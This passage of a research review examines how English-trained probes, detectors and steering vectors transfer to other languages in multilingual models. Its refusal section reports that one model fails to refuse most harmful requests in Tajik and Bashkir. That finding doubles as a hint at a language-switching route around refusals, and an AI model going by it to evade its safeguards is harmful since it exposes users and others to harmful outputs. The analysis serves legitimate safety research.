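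He then applied each probe to the other sixteen languages. Accuracy fell as syntactic distance increased (r = −0.66, 95% interval −0.79 to −0.50 when he resampled whole languages). None of 10,000 language-level permutations gave a correlation as strong. On his scale, English is 0.10 from German and 0.49 from Turkish.

Transfer accuracy can fall with distance because transfer loss grows or because within-language accuracy falls. In Rahbar's results, within-language accuracy fell with distance, with a correlation of −0.74 (interval −0.89 to −0.51) between a language's accuracy and its average distance from the other sixteen. Accuracy was highest in Finnish, at 0.901. It was 0.497 in Arabic, 0.493 in Turkish, 0.433 in Urdu and 0.375 in Hindi, all below the 0.5 expected from guessing.

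Each failed probe is the source for 16 of the 272 transfer results. Without the four languages whose probes failed, the correlation weakens to −0.47 and its interval is much wider, from −0.77 to +0.18. The permutation test still gives p = 0.025. That test estimates how often unrelated distances would produce such a correlation, whereas the interval reflects how much the estimate would change with a different sample of languages. Thirteen languages are enough to suggest the direction of the trend but not its size. The correlation may also be weaker partly because excluding the four languages narrows the range of distances.

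English is the source in only 16 of the 272 pairs, so the trend is weak evidence about English probes in particular. Removing English from the sample strengthens the correlation, so the pairs involving English follow the trend less closely than most. Rahbar does not say whether English probes do better or worse than their distances predict.

### Basque against the four failures

Rahbar gave nearly every language the same number of examples, but these were labelled pairs for training the probes. He did not hold pretraining text equal, and he lists a shortage of it among the possible causes of the four failures. The model's developers published the figures needed to check. Lin, Mihaylov and colleagues (2021), in *Few-shot Learning with Multilingual Generative Language Models*, give the number of tokens in XGLM's training corpus by language:

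| Language | Corpus (million tokens) | Average distance from the other languages | Within-language accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 105 | 0.310 | 0.755 |
| Urdu | 1,352 | 0.307 | 0.433 |
| Hindi | 3,448 | 0.302 | 0.375 |
| Arabic | 12,249 | 0.302 | 0.497 |
| Turkish | 12,413 | 0.397 | 0.493 |
| Finnish | 16,804 | under 0.25 | 0.901 |

Too little text does not seem to explain the failures. The corpus contains 13 times as much Urdu as Basque and 118 times as much Turkish, yet the Basque probe works and the other two do not. Estonian (3,287 million tokens) has slightly less text than Hindi, and Catalan (7,076 million) has less than Arabic or Turkish, but the Estonian and Catalan probes both score at least 0.75. German has far more text (89,224 million tokens), but its probe scores between 0.60 and 0.65, the lowest of the thirteen that work.

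The corpus figures overstate the differences in how much text the model was trained on in each language, because Lin and colleagues repeated text from languages with smaller corpora. They do not list the resulting amounts. For the tokenizer's training data, they sampled languages in proportion to n^0.3, where n is the size of the language's corpus. If they sampled the model's training text the same way, Turkish's lead over Basque would shrink from 118 to 1 to about 4 to 1. Basque would still come last, and repetition adds no new sentences. They also over-sampled Hindi by mistake, which makes a shortage of Hindi text a less likely explanation.

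Distance does not explain the failures either, since the probes work in Basque, the second most distant language in the sample. Rahbar also lists word structure as a possible cause. Turkish strings suffixes together and Arabic inserts vowels into a root of consonants, so the model may encode agreement differently in these languages than in most European ones. But Basque also strings suffixes together, as does Finnish, where the probes work too.

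A probe can also fail when the model knows the grammar. *Controlled Evaluation of Syntactic Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Kryvosheieva and Levy, 2024) tested XGLM-1.7B without a probe, by checking whether the model gave the grammatical version of a sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The model scored above chance on all eight tests of Basque agreement and on all the Hindi tests, which concern the link between case marking and verb aspect rather than agreement. Across the 18 models in the study, average accuracy was 87% in Hindi and 74% in Basque, whereas Rahbar's probes did better in Basque than in Hindi.

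*BLiMPPI* (2026), the benchmark that Rahbar used, lists six other models with accuracies between 87.6% and 97.5% on its Urdu pairs. One of them, a small Goldfish model trained only on Urdu, with a gigabyte of text, reached 96.4%. XGLM's corpus has almost eight gigabytes of Urdu. The comparison is not exact, because XGLM divides its capacity among 30 languages, but it suggests that XGLM had enough text to learn Urdu agreement.

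The number of probe-training pairs may matter more than it seems. An activation in XGLM-1.7B consists of 2,048 numbers, and most probes had 180 training pairs, so many directions separate the training examples perfectly. The probe will find one that also works on new sentences only if the grammatical difference is large compared with everything else that varies at the verb. Using 180 pairs across languages makes the comparison fair, but 180 may still be too few for some of them. Basque, with 163 pairs, is the best evidence that so few can be enough. Rahbar also used only one layer and one token position, and he notes that other layers or positions might yield working probes in the four languages.

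He suspects a fault in the Hindi result. An accuracy of 0.375 is 2.7 standard errors below chance, which is hard to explain by difficulty alone. The cause could be inverted labels or a probe that reads the wrong token because Hindi puts the verb last. Leaving Hindi out barely changes the correlation with linguistic distance, from −0.657 to −0.664.

### Steering with the probes' directions

Rahbar measured the effect of steering with these directions on

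margin = log P(grammatical sentence) − log P(ungrammatical sentence)

A language's own direction raised the margin by 6.21 more than a random direction of the same size did, which multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 500. Directions from other languages raised the margin by 2.85 on average, a factor of about 17, and beat the random direction in 223 of the 272 pairs.

Every language's direction helped on average across its sixteen targets, including the directions from the four languages whose probes failed. A direction that was pure noise should do no better than a random one. The failed probes therefore seem to have captured something about grammaticality, even though they could not classify sentences in their own language.

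The steering effect showed no clear relation to linguistic distance. The raw correlation was +0.08. Random directions tended to have larger effects in typologically unusual languages (r = +0.24, p = 0.081), so Rahbar subtracted the random-direction effect. The resulting correlation was −0.22, which is not significant when languages are the unit of analysis (p = 0.155). Among the thirteen languages with working probes, it was −0.09 (p = 0.70).

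Accuracy thus declines with distance, but steering does not clearly decline. One possible reason is that classification depends on the probe's threshold, which may be wrong for distant languages, while steering doesn't use the threshold. Reporting AUC for each pair would help test this. A simpler possibility is that seventeen languages are too few to detect a modest decline in steering.

### Swapping one direction between sentences

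Boguraev and colleagues looked for directions that control the model's behaviour from the start. Their method, distributed alignment search, uses pairs of sentences such as "The man near the cabinet" and "The men near the cabinet". The model should continue the first with "is" and the second with "are". Take b as the activation at some position in the first sentence and s as the activation at the same position in the second. The method replaces b with

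b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

where a is a direction of length 1. This gives b the value that s has along a and leaves everything else in b as it was. If a carries grammatical number, the model should now continue "The man near the cabinet" with "are".

Training adjusts *a* until the swap changes the prediction as often as possible. The researchers used 100 training steps with four sentence pairs each, keeping only pairs the model already handled correctly. To test transfer, they froze the direction learned in one language, such as English, and used it to swap activations between two sentences in another, such as the Italian *L'uomo vicino alla tavola* ("the man near the table") and *Gli uomini vicino alla tavola* ("the men near the table"). The score is higher the more the swap raises the probability of the new verb form and lowers that of the old one. They report the best layer for each position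 in the sentence.

The design avoids the threshold problem of ordinary probes. Both b and s come from the test language, so a constant shift in that language's activations cancels in s·a − b·a. A low score therefore means that the direction itself works less well.

The study covers fifteen languages and four models: mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2. It tests three constructions. The first is number agreement, as in the example above. The second is gender agreement, where a name determines a later pronoun ("Mary lied because she"). The third is the filler–gap construction, where a question word replaces the object of a later verb, so "I know what she saw" is complete but "I know that she saw" needs an object.

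Directions transferred between languages better than two controls did. One control paired the same sentences with unrelated words, and the other applied a direction to the wrong construction. For number agreement, the directions also worked on verbs absent from training, such as "has" and "have", so they captured more than a translation of "is" and "are".

Transfer was weaker between dissimilar languages. The researchers regressed the score on syntactic distance, separately at three positions in each construction:

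| Construction | Languages | Coefficients of distance at the three positions |
|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | 12 | −0.58, −0.56, −0.43 |
| Gender agreement | 13 | −0.46, −0.32, −0.50 |
| Filler–gap | 7 | −0.54, −0.78, −1.04 |

Each coefficient is the change in the score when distance rises by one standard deviation, and all nine are significant at p < 0.001. The largest, −1.04, comes from only five languages, because German and Dutch put the verb at the end of the clause and so are excluded at that position. The effect of distance was somewhat stronger in the larger models at three of the six agreement positions. With only four models, though, the effect of size is hard to separate from that of other differences in training.

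Linguistic distance may stand for something other than grammar, because it correlates with how many tokens languages share. A direction may work better in Spanish than in Russian because Spanish grammar is closer to that of the source language or because Spanish shares more tokens with it. Boguraev and colleagues measured token overlap in their test sentences and in FLORES+, a collection of 2,019 sentences translated into many languages. The overlap in the test sentences had the weaker correlations with their other measures. These correlations relate possible causes to one another, so they don't show how much each one affects transfer. Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because transfer also exceeded the controls between languages with different scripts.

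### Did the amount of data matter?

Boguraev and colleagues conclude that the amount of training data had little effect on sharing between languages. They tested this in mGPT, their only model with open training data, using the number of documents per language in mC4, the web corpus that supplied most of that data. For each language, they counted how many other languages its direction worked in (outward transfer) and how many other languages' directions worked in it (inward transfer). They repeated the counts for a range of cut-off scores and combined the results. They also computed each language's typological centrality, its average closeness to the other languages in the study.

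| Correlation | Number agreement | Gender agreement | Filler–gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents and outward transfer | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Documents and inward transfer | 0.25 | 0.77 | −0.06 |
| Documents and the mean of both | 0.23 (−0.40 to 0.71) | 0.72 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.20 (−0.65 to 0.83) |
| Centrality and the mean of both | 0.59 (0.02 to 0.87) | 0.85 (0.56 to 0.95) | 0.75 (−0.01 to 0.96) |

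The 95% intervals in brackets are calculated from the correlations and the numbers of languages using Fisher's standard formula, and do not appear in the paper. The intervals for number agreement and filler–gap are wide enough to include both a strong positive effect of data and a negative one. The authors call these correlations underpowered and suggestive.

The hypothesis they tested also differs from the data hypothesis about English probes. They expected directions from languages with much data to work elsewhere, and directions from other languages to work especially well in languages with little data. That predicts a negative correlation between a language's number of documents and inward transfer, whereas the data hypothesis predicts a positive one, because a direction from another language should fail where text is scarce. In gender agreement the correlation is 0.77, which counts against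 their hypothesis but agrees with the data hypothesis.

In all three constructions, transfer correlates more strongly with centrality than with the amount of training data, but the two predictors may overlap. For gender agreement, their separate contributions depend on how strongly they correlate with each other, which the paper does not report. In a regression with both predictors standardised, a correlation of 0.5 between them would give coefficients of 0.39 for data and 0.65 for centrality, and a correlation of 0.7 would give 0.25 and 0.68. The data coefficient would reach zero only at a correlation of about 0.85. These figures are uncertain because the sample has only thirteen languages, but they do not support dismissing data as a factor for gender agreement.

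The choice of languages also makes it hard to detect an effect of training data. In 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction, the model chose the right form at least 90% of the time, and accuracy fell below 80% only once. Most of these languages are well resourced, according to the study. A shortage of text should do the most harm where a model has not learned the construction, and the study includes almost no such cases. It also includes none of the four languages in which Rahbar's probes failed. Its result might hold only for languages with more than some minimum amount of text.

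The main regression has no term for data share, but its random terms for the training and test languages absorb much of any general advantage a language gets from having plentiful text. The distance coefficients therefore rest largely on comparisons between language pairs. If an Italian direction works better in Spanish than in Russian, and a Bulgarian direction does the reverse, a general advantage of Spanish or Russian cannot explain both. The regression is better evidence for an effect of linguistic distance than Rahbar's correlation, which doesn't adjust for such advantages, and it uses languages that the models handle well.

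The comparison between language pairs shows that similarity between two languages helps a direction transfer, but it cannot show how much of an English direction's weakness in Korean, for example, comes from Korean grammar and how much from the amount of Korean text. When English is the only source, each test language has one distance from English and one share of the training data, so a separate term for each test language would absorb the effects of both.

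## Probes for factual errors, opinions, sentiment and refusal

Probes for grammatical agreement have an obvious reason to fail in distant languages, which mark agreement in different places and with different forms. Grammatical distance is a less obvious obstacle to probes for factual errors, sentiment or harmful requests, because these properties don't depend on word order or suffixes. Even so, English probes and steering vectors for them do worse in most other languages.

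### Detecting factual errors in five languages

Datta and colleagues asked four language models, two from Mistral and two from Meta's Llama family, the same questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu. Three sets of about 2,500 factual questions cover the capital of a place, the country where something is located, and a place's official language. Two more sets contain multiple-choice exam questions in science and the humanities, and have no Urdu version. The detectors predict whether an answer is right from the model's last layer at the first token of the answer. One version uses the output of the layer's attention component, and the other uses its fully connected activations.

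The models themselves did far worse outside English. Their average accuracy on capitals was 77% in English, 64% in German, 32% in Hindi, 28% in Bengali and 26% in Urdu. Detectors trained on the test language lost much less. For Urdu, the attention detector had an average AUC of 70 on a scale where guessing scores 50, compared with 80 for English. Datta and colleagues express the contrast as

log₁₀(accuracy drop / AUC drop) = log₁₀(51 / 10) = 0.71

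A value of 1 would mean accuracy fell ten times as many points as the AUC. The measure makes detectors look more stable than they are, because accuracy can fall to zero while a useless detector still has an AUC of about 50. In Urdu, the models lost two thirds of their accuracy and the detector lost a third of its advantage over guessing.

One proposed explanation is that a detector has an easier task than the model. The model chooses each token from its whole vocabulary, and this choice becomes much less certain in languages with little training data, whereas a detector always chooses between two options. That could explain why a detector trained on Urdu works in Urdu, but not why one trained on English fails there.

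### Splitting the drop

The paper's percentages for English-trained detectors differ slightly between its text and its tables. For capitals in German, for example, the average drop is 19% in one place and 22% in another. The figures below are averages of each model's AUC with the attention detector, taken from the paper's appendix.

| Questions | Language | Own detector | English detector | Total drop | Drop with own detector | Transfer loss |
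|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual (English: 82.0) | German | 82.8 | 64.4 | 17.6 | −0.8 | 18.4 |
| | Hindi | 77.1 | 56.1 | 25.9 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| | Bengali | 78.1 | 59.4 | 22.6 | 3.9 | 18.7 |
| | Urdu | 77.9 | 53.7 | 28.3 | 4.1 | 24.2 |
| Multiple-choice (English: 76.6) | German | 73.1 | 70.0 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| | Hindi | 67.4 | 61.6 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 5.8 |
| | Bengali | 63.0 | 61.1 | 15.5 | 13.6 | 1.9 |

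On the factual questions, transfer loss accounts for all of the drop in German and more than four fifths of it in the other three languages. The models encode whether their answer is right almost as clearly in Urdu as in English, but the English detector misses most of that information. On the multiple-choice questions, more than half of the drop remains even with a detector trained on the language itself. Bengali's transfer loss is small there because its own detector scores only 63, which leaves little room for loss, and not because the English detector transfers well.

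Results from semantic entropy, a method that needs no training labels, also confirm that the information is available. The method samples many answers to the same question, groups them by meaning and measures how much they disagree. In Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, it beat the English-trained detector on all three sets of factual questions, with average AUCs between 59 and 70.

Some of the drop with a language's own detector may come from how the answers were marked. Datta and colleagues counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. When they checked samples by hand, this rule had correctly marked every English answer about official languages but only 78% of the Bengali ones. Most of the errors were right answers rejected because their spelling differed from the reference, and such wrong labels lower the AUC of any detector. The smallest model's results are also noisy because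 it answered only 5% of the country questions correctly in Bengali and Urdu, which leaves about 25 right answers in a test set of 500.

Training one detector on all five languages removed most of the transfer loss. On capitals, its average AUC was 72 in German, 68 in Hindi, 71 in Bengali and 67 in Urdu, within three points of each language's own detector. So a single detector can work in all five languages, but training on English alone doesn't put the boundary in the right place for the other four.

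Datta and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented case in which wrong answers have lower activations than right ones in English but higher ones in Urdu. The English detector would then rank nearly every pair of Urdu answers in the wrong order, giving an AUC close to zero. Their measured average AUCs mostly lie between 50 and 70, which suggests that the signals are weakly related across languages rather than reversed. A constant shift in the activations might also contribute, because these detectors, unlike linear probes, can rank answers differently after a shift.

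### German, Bengali, Hindi and Urdu compared

Three comparisons in Datta and colleagues' results are relevant to whether scarce data or linguistic distance explains the failures. However, they did not set out to separate the two, and four languages are too few for a regression. The conclusions this report draws from the comparisons are inferences that the paper does not make.

The English detector loses about a fifth of its AUC in German, which is more than half of its advantage over guessing. German is close to English, uses the same script and has plentiful text, so the loss should be small under either hypothesis. On the country questions, German has the largest transfer loss of the four languages, at 26 points compared with 18 to 22 for the others.

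The transfer loss may come from the detector's position in the last layer. Activations there are used to predict the next token, so a detector trained on them may learn features of English answer words, such as "Germany", that don't carry over to "Deutschland". On the multiple-choice exam questions, where answers begin with A, B, C or D in every language, the German transfer loss is only 3 points. This evidence is only suggestive, because the exam questions also differ from the factual ones in topic and length. Asking the country questions in multiple-choice form, or training the detector on a middle layer, would be a better test. If the explanation is right, part of the loss in Hindi, Bengali and Urdu also comes from the form of the answers rather than from scarce data or distant grammar.

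**Bengali and Hindi.** The paper describes Bengali as resource-poor, and Hindi has more text online, so the data hypothesis predicts a larger loss for Bengali. With the attention detector, Bengali loses slightly less than Hindi on the factual questions, but this result depends on which tokens the detector reads. Datta and colleagues also ran a second version of the experiment on three of the four models, averaging the readings over up to ten answer tokens. The table gives the total drop for those three models in both versions.

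| Detector | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, first token | 17.4 | 25.1 | 23.3 | 28.4 |
| Activations, first token | 18.1 | 24.4 | 23.7 | 28.0 |
| Attention, ten tokens | 12.1 | 19.3 | 27.3 | 21.3 |
| Activations, ten tokens | 11.4 | 21.4 | 25.6 | 20.4 |

When the detector reads ten tokens, it loses 4 to 8 points more in Bengali than in Hindi, as the data hypothesis predicts. From the first-token results alone, one would probably conclude that data made no difference between the two languages. Reading ten tokens instead of one also reduces the German loss by about a third, which fits the idea that a detector reading one token depends too much on the first word of the answer.

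Hindi and Urdu share most of their grammar but differ in script and in the amount of text available. Agreement probes failed in both languages in Rahbar's study, but factual-error detectors work in both, so they allow a more informative comparison. Depending on the detector, Urdu's total drop ranges from 3.6 points more than Hindi's to 1 point less. The losses are similar, as one would expect if grammar were the main cause.

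The first-token results are weak evidence for this, because the English detector scores only 53 to 58 in both Hindi and Urdu and could hardly do much worse. With ten tokens it scores 61 to 64, which leaves more room for a difference, but the two languages still lose similar amounts. However, the paper doesn't report how much Hindi and Urdu text these models were trained on. If the amounts differ only modestly, the data hypothesis also predicts similar losses. The comparison also doesn't rule out an effect of script, since neither language shares its script with English.

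### Do similar probe vectors mean similar directions?

The data hypothesis had some earlier support. Li and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the weight vectors of their probes for 16 languages. One set of probes classified statements about the locations of cities as true or false, and another classified opinions of hotels as positive or negative. In a Qwen model with 1.8 billion parameters, similarity to the English vector for hotel opinions was above 0.6 in most layers for German and French, but typically below 0.3 for Tamil, Telugu and Oriya.

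Chinese and Russian were among the languages with plentiful training data and similar vectors, although neither uses the Latin script. This favours data over script as the explanation. But all nine languages in the scarce-data group are far from English in grammar, script or both, so the study has no language like West Frisian, which is close to English but has little training data. Hawaiian and Turkmen use the Latin script, as English does, but their probes were much less accurate than the German ones.

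The similarities are also hard to interpret because badly estimated vectors look dissimilar even when the underlying directions are the same. Suppose two languages share the direction t exactly, and training adds independent noise n₁ and n₂ to the two probes. The noise vectors are almost at right angles to t and to each other when the activations have thousands of dimensions, so

cos(t + n₁, t + n₂) ≈ ‖t‖² / (‖t‖² + ‖n‖²)

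where ‖n‖ is the typical length of the noise. If noise makes up half of each vector's squared length, the similarity is 0.5, and if it makes up four fifths, the similarity is 0.2. The probes for this Qwen model had 2,048 weights each and 800 training examples for the hotel opinions, so a good deal of noise is likely.

Many of the scarce-language probes appear to have learned little, judging by their accuracy on the statements about cities. In the same model, the probes for seven of the nine scarce languages scored below chance (0.5). With about 300 test statements, the lowest score in the study, 0.33 for Burmese in the smallest model, is almost six standard errors below chance, which points to a fault in the data or the split. Memorisation could be the cause if the dataset includes a true and a false statement about each city, because a probe that remembers the label of one will get the other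 wrong.

Probe accuracy also differed among languages with plentiful training data. The Chinese and Russian probes for city statements were less accurate than the German ones in all five models. In the largest Qwen model, the Chinese and Russian probes both scored 0.88, while the German probe scored 0.98. Yet Qwen was trained on a great deal of Chinese, and *Improving Multilingual Language Models by Aligning Representations through Steering* (Mahmoud, Semage and colleagues, 2025) describes the training text of this model generation as dominated by Chinese. Translation errors in the Chinese and Russian statements may explain part of the gap.

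Mahmoud and colleagues compared the overall activations for English and other languages, rather than the direction for one property. In Llama 2, French, German, Italian and Spanish were more similar to English than Thai, Bengali and Telugu were. The four European languages have plentiful training data and are close to English, so that finding doesn't separate the two causes. But some languages with scarce training data aligned better with English in Aya 23, a multilingual model, than in Llama 2. Distance from English can't explain that difference, though the models also differ in many ways besides their training data.

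### Steering sentiment in eleven languages

Steering also tests whether a direction carries over from English. In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages*, Laurent, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2026) built sentiment vectors from word lists instead of sentences. They subtracted the model's average activation on words that people had rated very negative from its average on words rated very positive. As the model continued a neutral prompt such as "He turned on the computer", they added a multiple of this vector to make the text more positive or subtracted it to make the text more negative. They changed only selected layers, and within those only the activation dimensions most useful for distinguishing the two word lists.

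A continuation counts as a success if it has the intended sentiment and is in the prompt's language. GPT-4.1 judged the sentiment, and a separate classifier identified the language. The table gives the success rate in percent for vectors built only from English words, with 1,000 prompts per language. The resource groups come from the paper.

| Language | Resources | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 | Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
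| English | High | 95.0 | 44.5 | 66.4 |
| German | High | 90.7 | 45.4 | 53.8 |
| Chinese | High | 86.8 | 53.4 | 34.3 |
| Japanese | High | 80.2 | 23.9 | 20.8 |
| Indonesian | Mid | 82.3 | 42.9 | 38.6 |
| Estonian | Mid | 78.0 | 19.2 | 22.1 |
| Icelandic | Mid | 62.3 | 12.1 | 20.0 |
| Basque | Mid | 54.7 | 9.2 | 19.6 |
| Hausa | Low | 54.6 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| Javanese | Low | 37.8 | 10.2 | 4.7 |
| Sundanese | Low | 25.6 | 4.7 | 7.5 |

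Two comparisons in these results favour the data hypothesis. Indonesian, Javanese and Sundanese are related languages usually written in the Latin script, yet English steering works two to eight times as often in Indonesian as in the other two, except in Qwen3, where it works nine times as often as in Sundanese. Icelandic is a Germanic language like English but has little text, and steering works less often in it than in Japanese in all three models, although the difference in Llama 3.2 is under one point.

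Linguistic distance may still matter among languages with plentiful text. The English vector works better in German than in Chinese in Gemma 3, and much better in Llama 3.2. In Qwen3, it works better in Chinese than in German or even English. Laurent and colleagues attribute this result to Qwen3's focus on English and Chinese. Neither this result nor the reversal that Guo and colleagues found in a mostly Chinese model fits a fixed penalty for distance from English.

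These success rates correspond more closely to the total drop than to transfer loss. A model that continues a Javanese prompt in Indonesian is marked as a failure even if the sentiment is right, so the score also reflects how well the model writes Javanese. The results don't include a vector built from Javanese words alone, and the closest substitute is one that pools translated word lists from all eleven languages. In Gemma 3, the pooled vector raised the success rate from 54.7% to 60.7% in Basque and from 54.6% to 58.9% in Hausa, but only from 37.8% to 37.9% in Javanese. The small gain in Javanese suggests that the English direction isn't the main obstacle, but this evidence is limited because Javanese words contribute only a small part of the pooled vector.

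The size of the steering vector also matters. Javanese activations in Gemma 3 have a length of about 2,000, much shorter than English ones, while the pooled steering vector has a length of about 5,000. At full strength, the intervention often made the text incoherent, which Laurent and colleagues call linguistic collapse. They argue that the same vector can be moderate for English and overwhelming for Javanese. An English vector could therefore fail in a language with little training data even if it pointed in exactly the right direction.

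The sentiment judgements add further uncertainty. Laurent and colleagues checked some of them with native speakers, but warn that GPT-4.1 may be less reliable in Javanese and Sundanese. They also translated the English word list into the other languages without asking speakers to rate the words again.

### Refusal and uneven safety training

For refusal, a third possible cause is a lack of refusal training in the other language. Chat models learn to refuse harmful requests mainly in a training stage after pretraining, and developers may include few or no examples in some languages. A refusal direction could then transfer poorly to a language even if pretraining included plenty of text in it and the language's grammar resembled that of English.

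Researchers compute the refusal direction as in a mass-mean probe, with harmful and harmless requests as the two classes. In 2025, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues claimed that this direction is universal, meaning that a direction from any language in which the model reliably refuses also works in the others. Ivanova objects that only one of their fourteen languages, Yoruba, was clearly low-resource, and that transfer was limited in that language.

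She added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik and tested one model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. To measure how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, she used the silhouette score. For each request, it compares the average distance a to requests of the same kind with the average distance b to requests of the other kind:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

The average over all requests is near 1 if the two kinds form tight, distant groups and near 0 if they overlap. The table's last two columns show the share of harmful requests the model did not refuse, before and after she added the English refusal direction to its activations.

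| Language | Script | Resource class | Silhouette score | Not refused | With English direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 5 | 0.356 | 4.9% | – |
| Belarusian | Cyrillic | 3 | 0.169 | 24.7% | 1% |
| Yoruba | Latin | 2 | 0.085 | 61.5% | – |
| Tajik | Cyrillic | 1 | 0.065 | 92.0% | 43% |
| Bashkir | Cyrillic | 1 | 0.046 | 87.9% | 41% |

The English refusal direction removes 96% of the failures to refuse in Belarusian, but only 53% in Tajik and Bashkir. Script alone cannot explain the difference, because all three languages use Cyrillic. Although Yoruba uses the Latin script, like English, its harmful and harmless requests are less well separated than the Belarusian ones.

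The amount of training data fits the pattern better than linguistic distance does. Silhouette scores fall as the resource class falls, and Tajik and Bashkir get similar results although Tajik is Indo-European, like English, and Bashkir is Turkic. Belarusian probably also benefits from the large amount of Russian text online, since the two languages share a script and have similar vocabulary and grammar. Tajik may benefit less from Farsi text because the scripts differ. These explanations are inferences from five languages in one model.

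Safety training could explain the same pattern, because developers are likely to provide more safety examples in languages with more text. Ivanova groups the languages by how often the model refuses and treats a low refusal rate as a sign of weak safety training, but she has no information about the examples used. The rate could also be low because the model barely understands the requests. She counts anything other than a refusal as compliance, including a confused answer to a Bashkir request. The requests are machine translations, and she is least confident in the Bashkir ones.

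The silhouette scores may also understate how well the model separates requests in the scarcest languages, because they all come from layer 30, where Ivanova extracted the English direction. The Bashkir direction is most similar to the English one in layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction in layers 20 to 25. At layer 30, the Bashkir and English directions have a cosine similarity of about −0.01, yet adding the English direction halves the failures in Bashkir. A low similarity between two languages' vectors, of the kind Li and colleagues measured, therefore doesn't rule out an effect of the English direction in the other language. However, Ivanova doesn't report a comparison with a random direction of the same size, or say whether the model still answers harmless requests in Bashkir after the intervention. Some of the restored refusals could therefore come from disturbing the model in general.

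Comparing a model before and after safety training would help distinguish the causes. Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic, so a model that handles Bashkir well should separate them to some extent even before safety training. If it separates them poorly at that stage, uneven safety training can't be the reason for the poor separation. If it separates them well and only the refusals are missing after safety training, a shortage of safety examples is the more likely cause.

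## Regressions on fine-tuned models across many languages

Probe studies rarely include more than about twenty languages. Studies of fine-tuned transfer, in which researchers train a whole model on a task in one language and test it in another, include up to 266. They address much the same question, because a tagger trained on English can work in Swedish only if the model represents nouns and verbs similarly in both languages. When such a tagger fails, the usual explanations are again scarce pretraining text and linguistic distance.

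This evidence applies only partly to probes. A probe uses fixed activations, whereas fine-tuning changes the weights that produce them. Fine-tuning on English examples may make other languages' activations more similar to English ones, so a fine-tuned model might succeed where a probe would fail. It may also make the model worse at those languages. Most of these studies report only the score in the target language or the total drop from English, and both measures combine the effects of weak encoding and transfer loss. The results most relevant to probes come from the few studies that freeze the model and train only a classifier on top.

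### Ranking sources for a fixed target

This literature grew out of the practical problem of choosing which language to train a parser on when the target language has no labelled data. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Choosing Transfer Languages for Cross-Lingual Learning*, built a system called LangRank to predict the best choice. They trained and tested models on thousands of language pairs, including 2,862 for translation into English and 870 for parsing. They then trained decision trees to rank the possible source languages for each target, and tested the trees on held-out targets.

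The trees used two groups of predictors. One covers properties of the datasets, such as their size and the number of words they share, and the other consists of six distances from URIEL. In the table, 100 means the top three sources were the true best three in the right order.

| Predictors | Translation | Entity linking | Tagging | Parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of dataset sizes alone | 3.7 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 24.8 |
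| Syntactic distance alone | 14.8 | 46.4 | 4.1 | 22.9 |
| LangRank, URIEL distances | 32.6 | 58.1 | 16.6 | 59.6 |
| LangRank, dataset features | 53.7 | 17.0 | 26.5 | 65.0 |
| LangRank, both | 51.1 | 63.0 | 28.9 | 65.0 |

Linguistic distance was often a poor guide on its own. For translation from Bengali, the best additional languages were Hungarian and Turkish, while Hindi ranked 27th and Marathi 41st. Lin and colleagues suggest that Hungarian and Turkish may have done well because their datasets were large.

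These results provide little evidence for or against the data hypothesis for English probes. "Size" here means the number of labelled examples or translated sentences, because none of the systems contained a pretrained multilingual language model. The method also compares source languages for one target language at a time, so a shortage of target-language text that lowers every source's score equally does not change the ranking. Testing the data hypothesis requires keeping the source fixed and comparing targets.

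### Does distance matter for grammar and data for meaning?

In *From Zero to Hero*, Lauscher, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned mBERT and XLM-R only on English and tested them on five tasks, each in 10 to 14 other languages. They correlated the scores with each language's lang2vec similarity to English and its amount of pretraining text. Scores for part-of-speech tagging and parsing correlated strongly with syntactic similarity to English and less strongly with the amount of text. Scores for natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and question answering correlated very strongly with the amount of text. Their explanation is that a model needs more text to learn meaning than to learn structure.

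The common summary of the finding, "distance for grammar, data for meaning", is too simple, because syntactic similarity also correlated well with the inference scores and with mBERT's question-answering scores. In the regressions, similarity alone roughly predicted scores on the grammatical tasks, whereas predicting inference and question-answering scores required both similarity and the amount of text.

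Five languages appear in all the tasks. The table gives mBERT's total drop from English, in points, for each of them. The languages run from most to least pretraining text, by the sizes Goworek and Dubossarsky list.

| Language | Parsing | Tagging | Inference | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 28.1 | 16.0 | 13.5 | 19.2 |
| Chinese | 43.9 | 38.0 | 13.6 | 22.9 |
| Arabic | 56.4 | 40.1 | 17.3 | 24.7 |
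| Turkish | 46.0 | 35.9 | 20.6 | 34.2 |
| Hindi | 36.1 | 33.4 | 21.3 | 28.6 |

The drop in inference grows steadily as the amount of text shrinks, but the drop in parsing does not. When the same sizes are matched to every available score, the correlation between log size and the drop is −0.85 for inference (ten languages, 95% interval −0.96 to −0.47) and −0.24 for parsing (eleven languages, −0.73 to 0.42). These correlations, which neither paper reports, are consistent with the claim, but ten languages are too few to establish much.

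The Hindi figures may be wrong. For both models, the published drops for Hindi are identical to those for Hebrew in parsing, tagging and named-entity recognition, which suggests a copying error. Leaving Hindi out changes the parsing correlation only to −0.30, but removes the table's clearest case of a language with little text and a fairly small parsing drop.

A more serious problem is that Lauscher and colleagues trained the models differently for the two kinds of task. They fine-tuned the whole model for inference and question answering, but for tagging, parsing and named-entity recognition they froze it and trained only a classifier, because this worked slightly better. The contrast between grammar and meaning is therefore also a contrast between something close to probing and full fine-tuning. The test languages also differed between tasks. The inference test includes French, Spanish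 and German, which are close to English and have plentiful text, so some of the effect attributed to the amount of text there may be due to linguistic distance.

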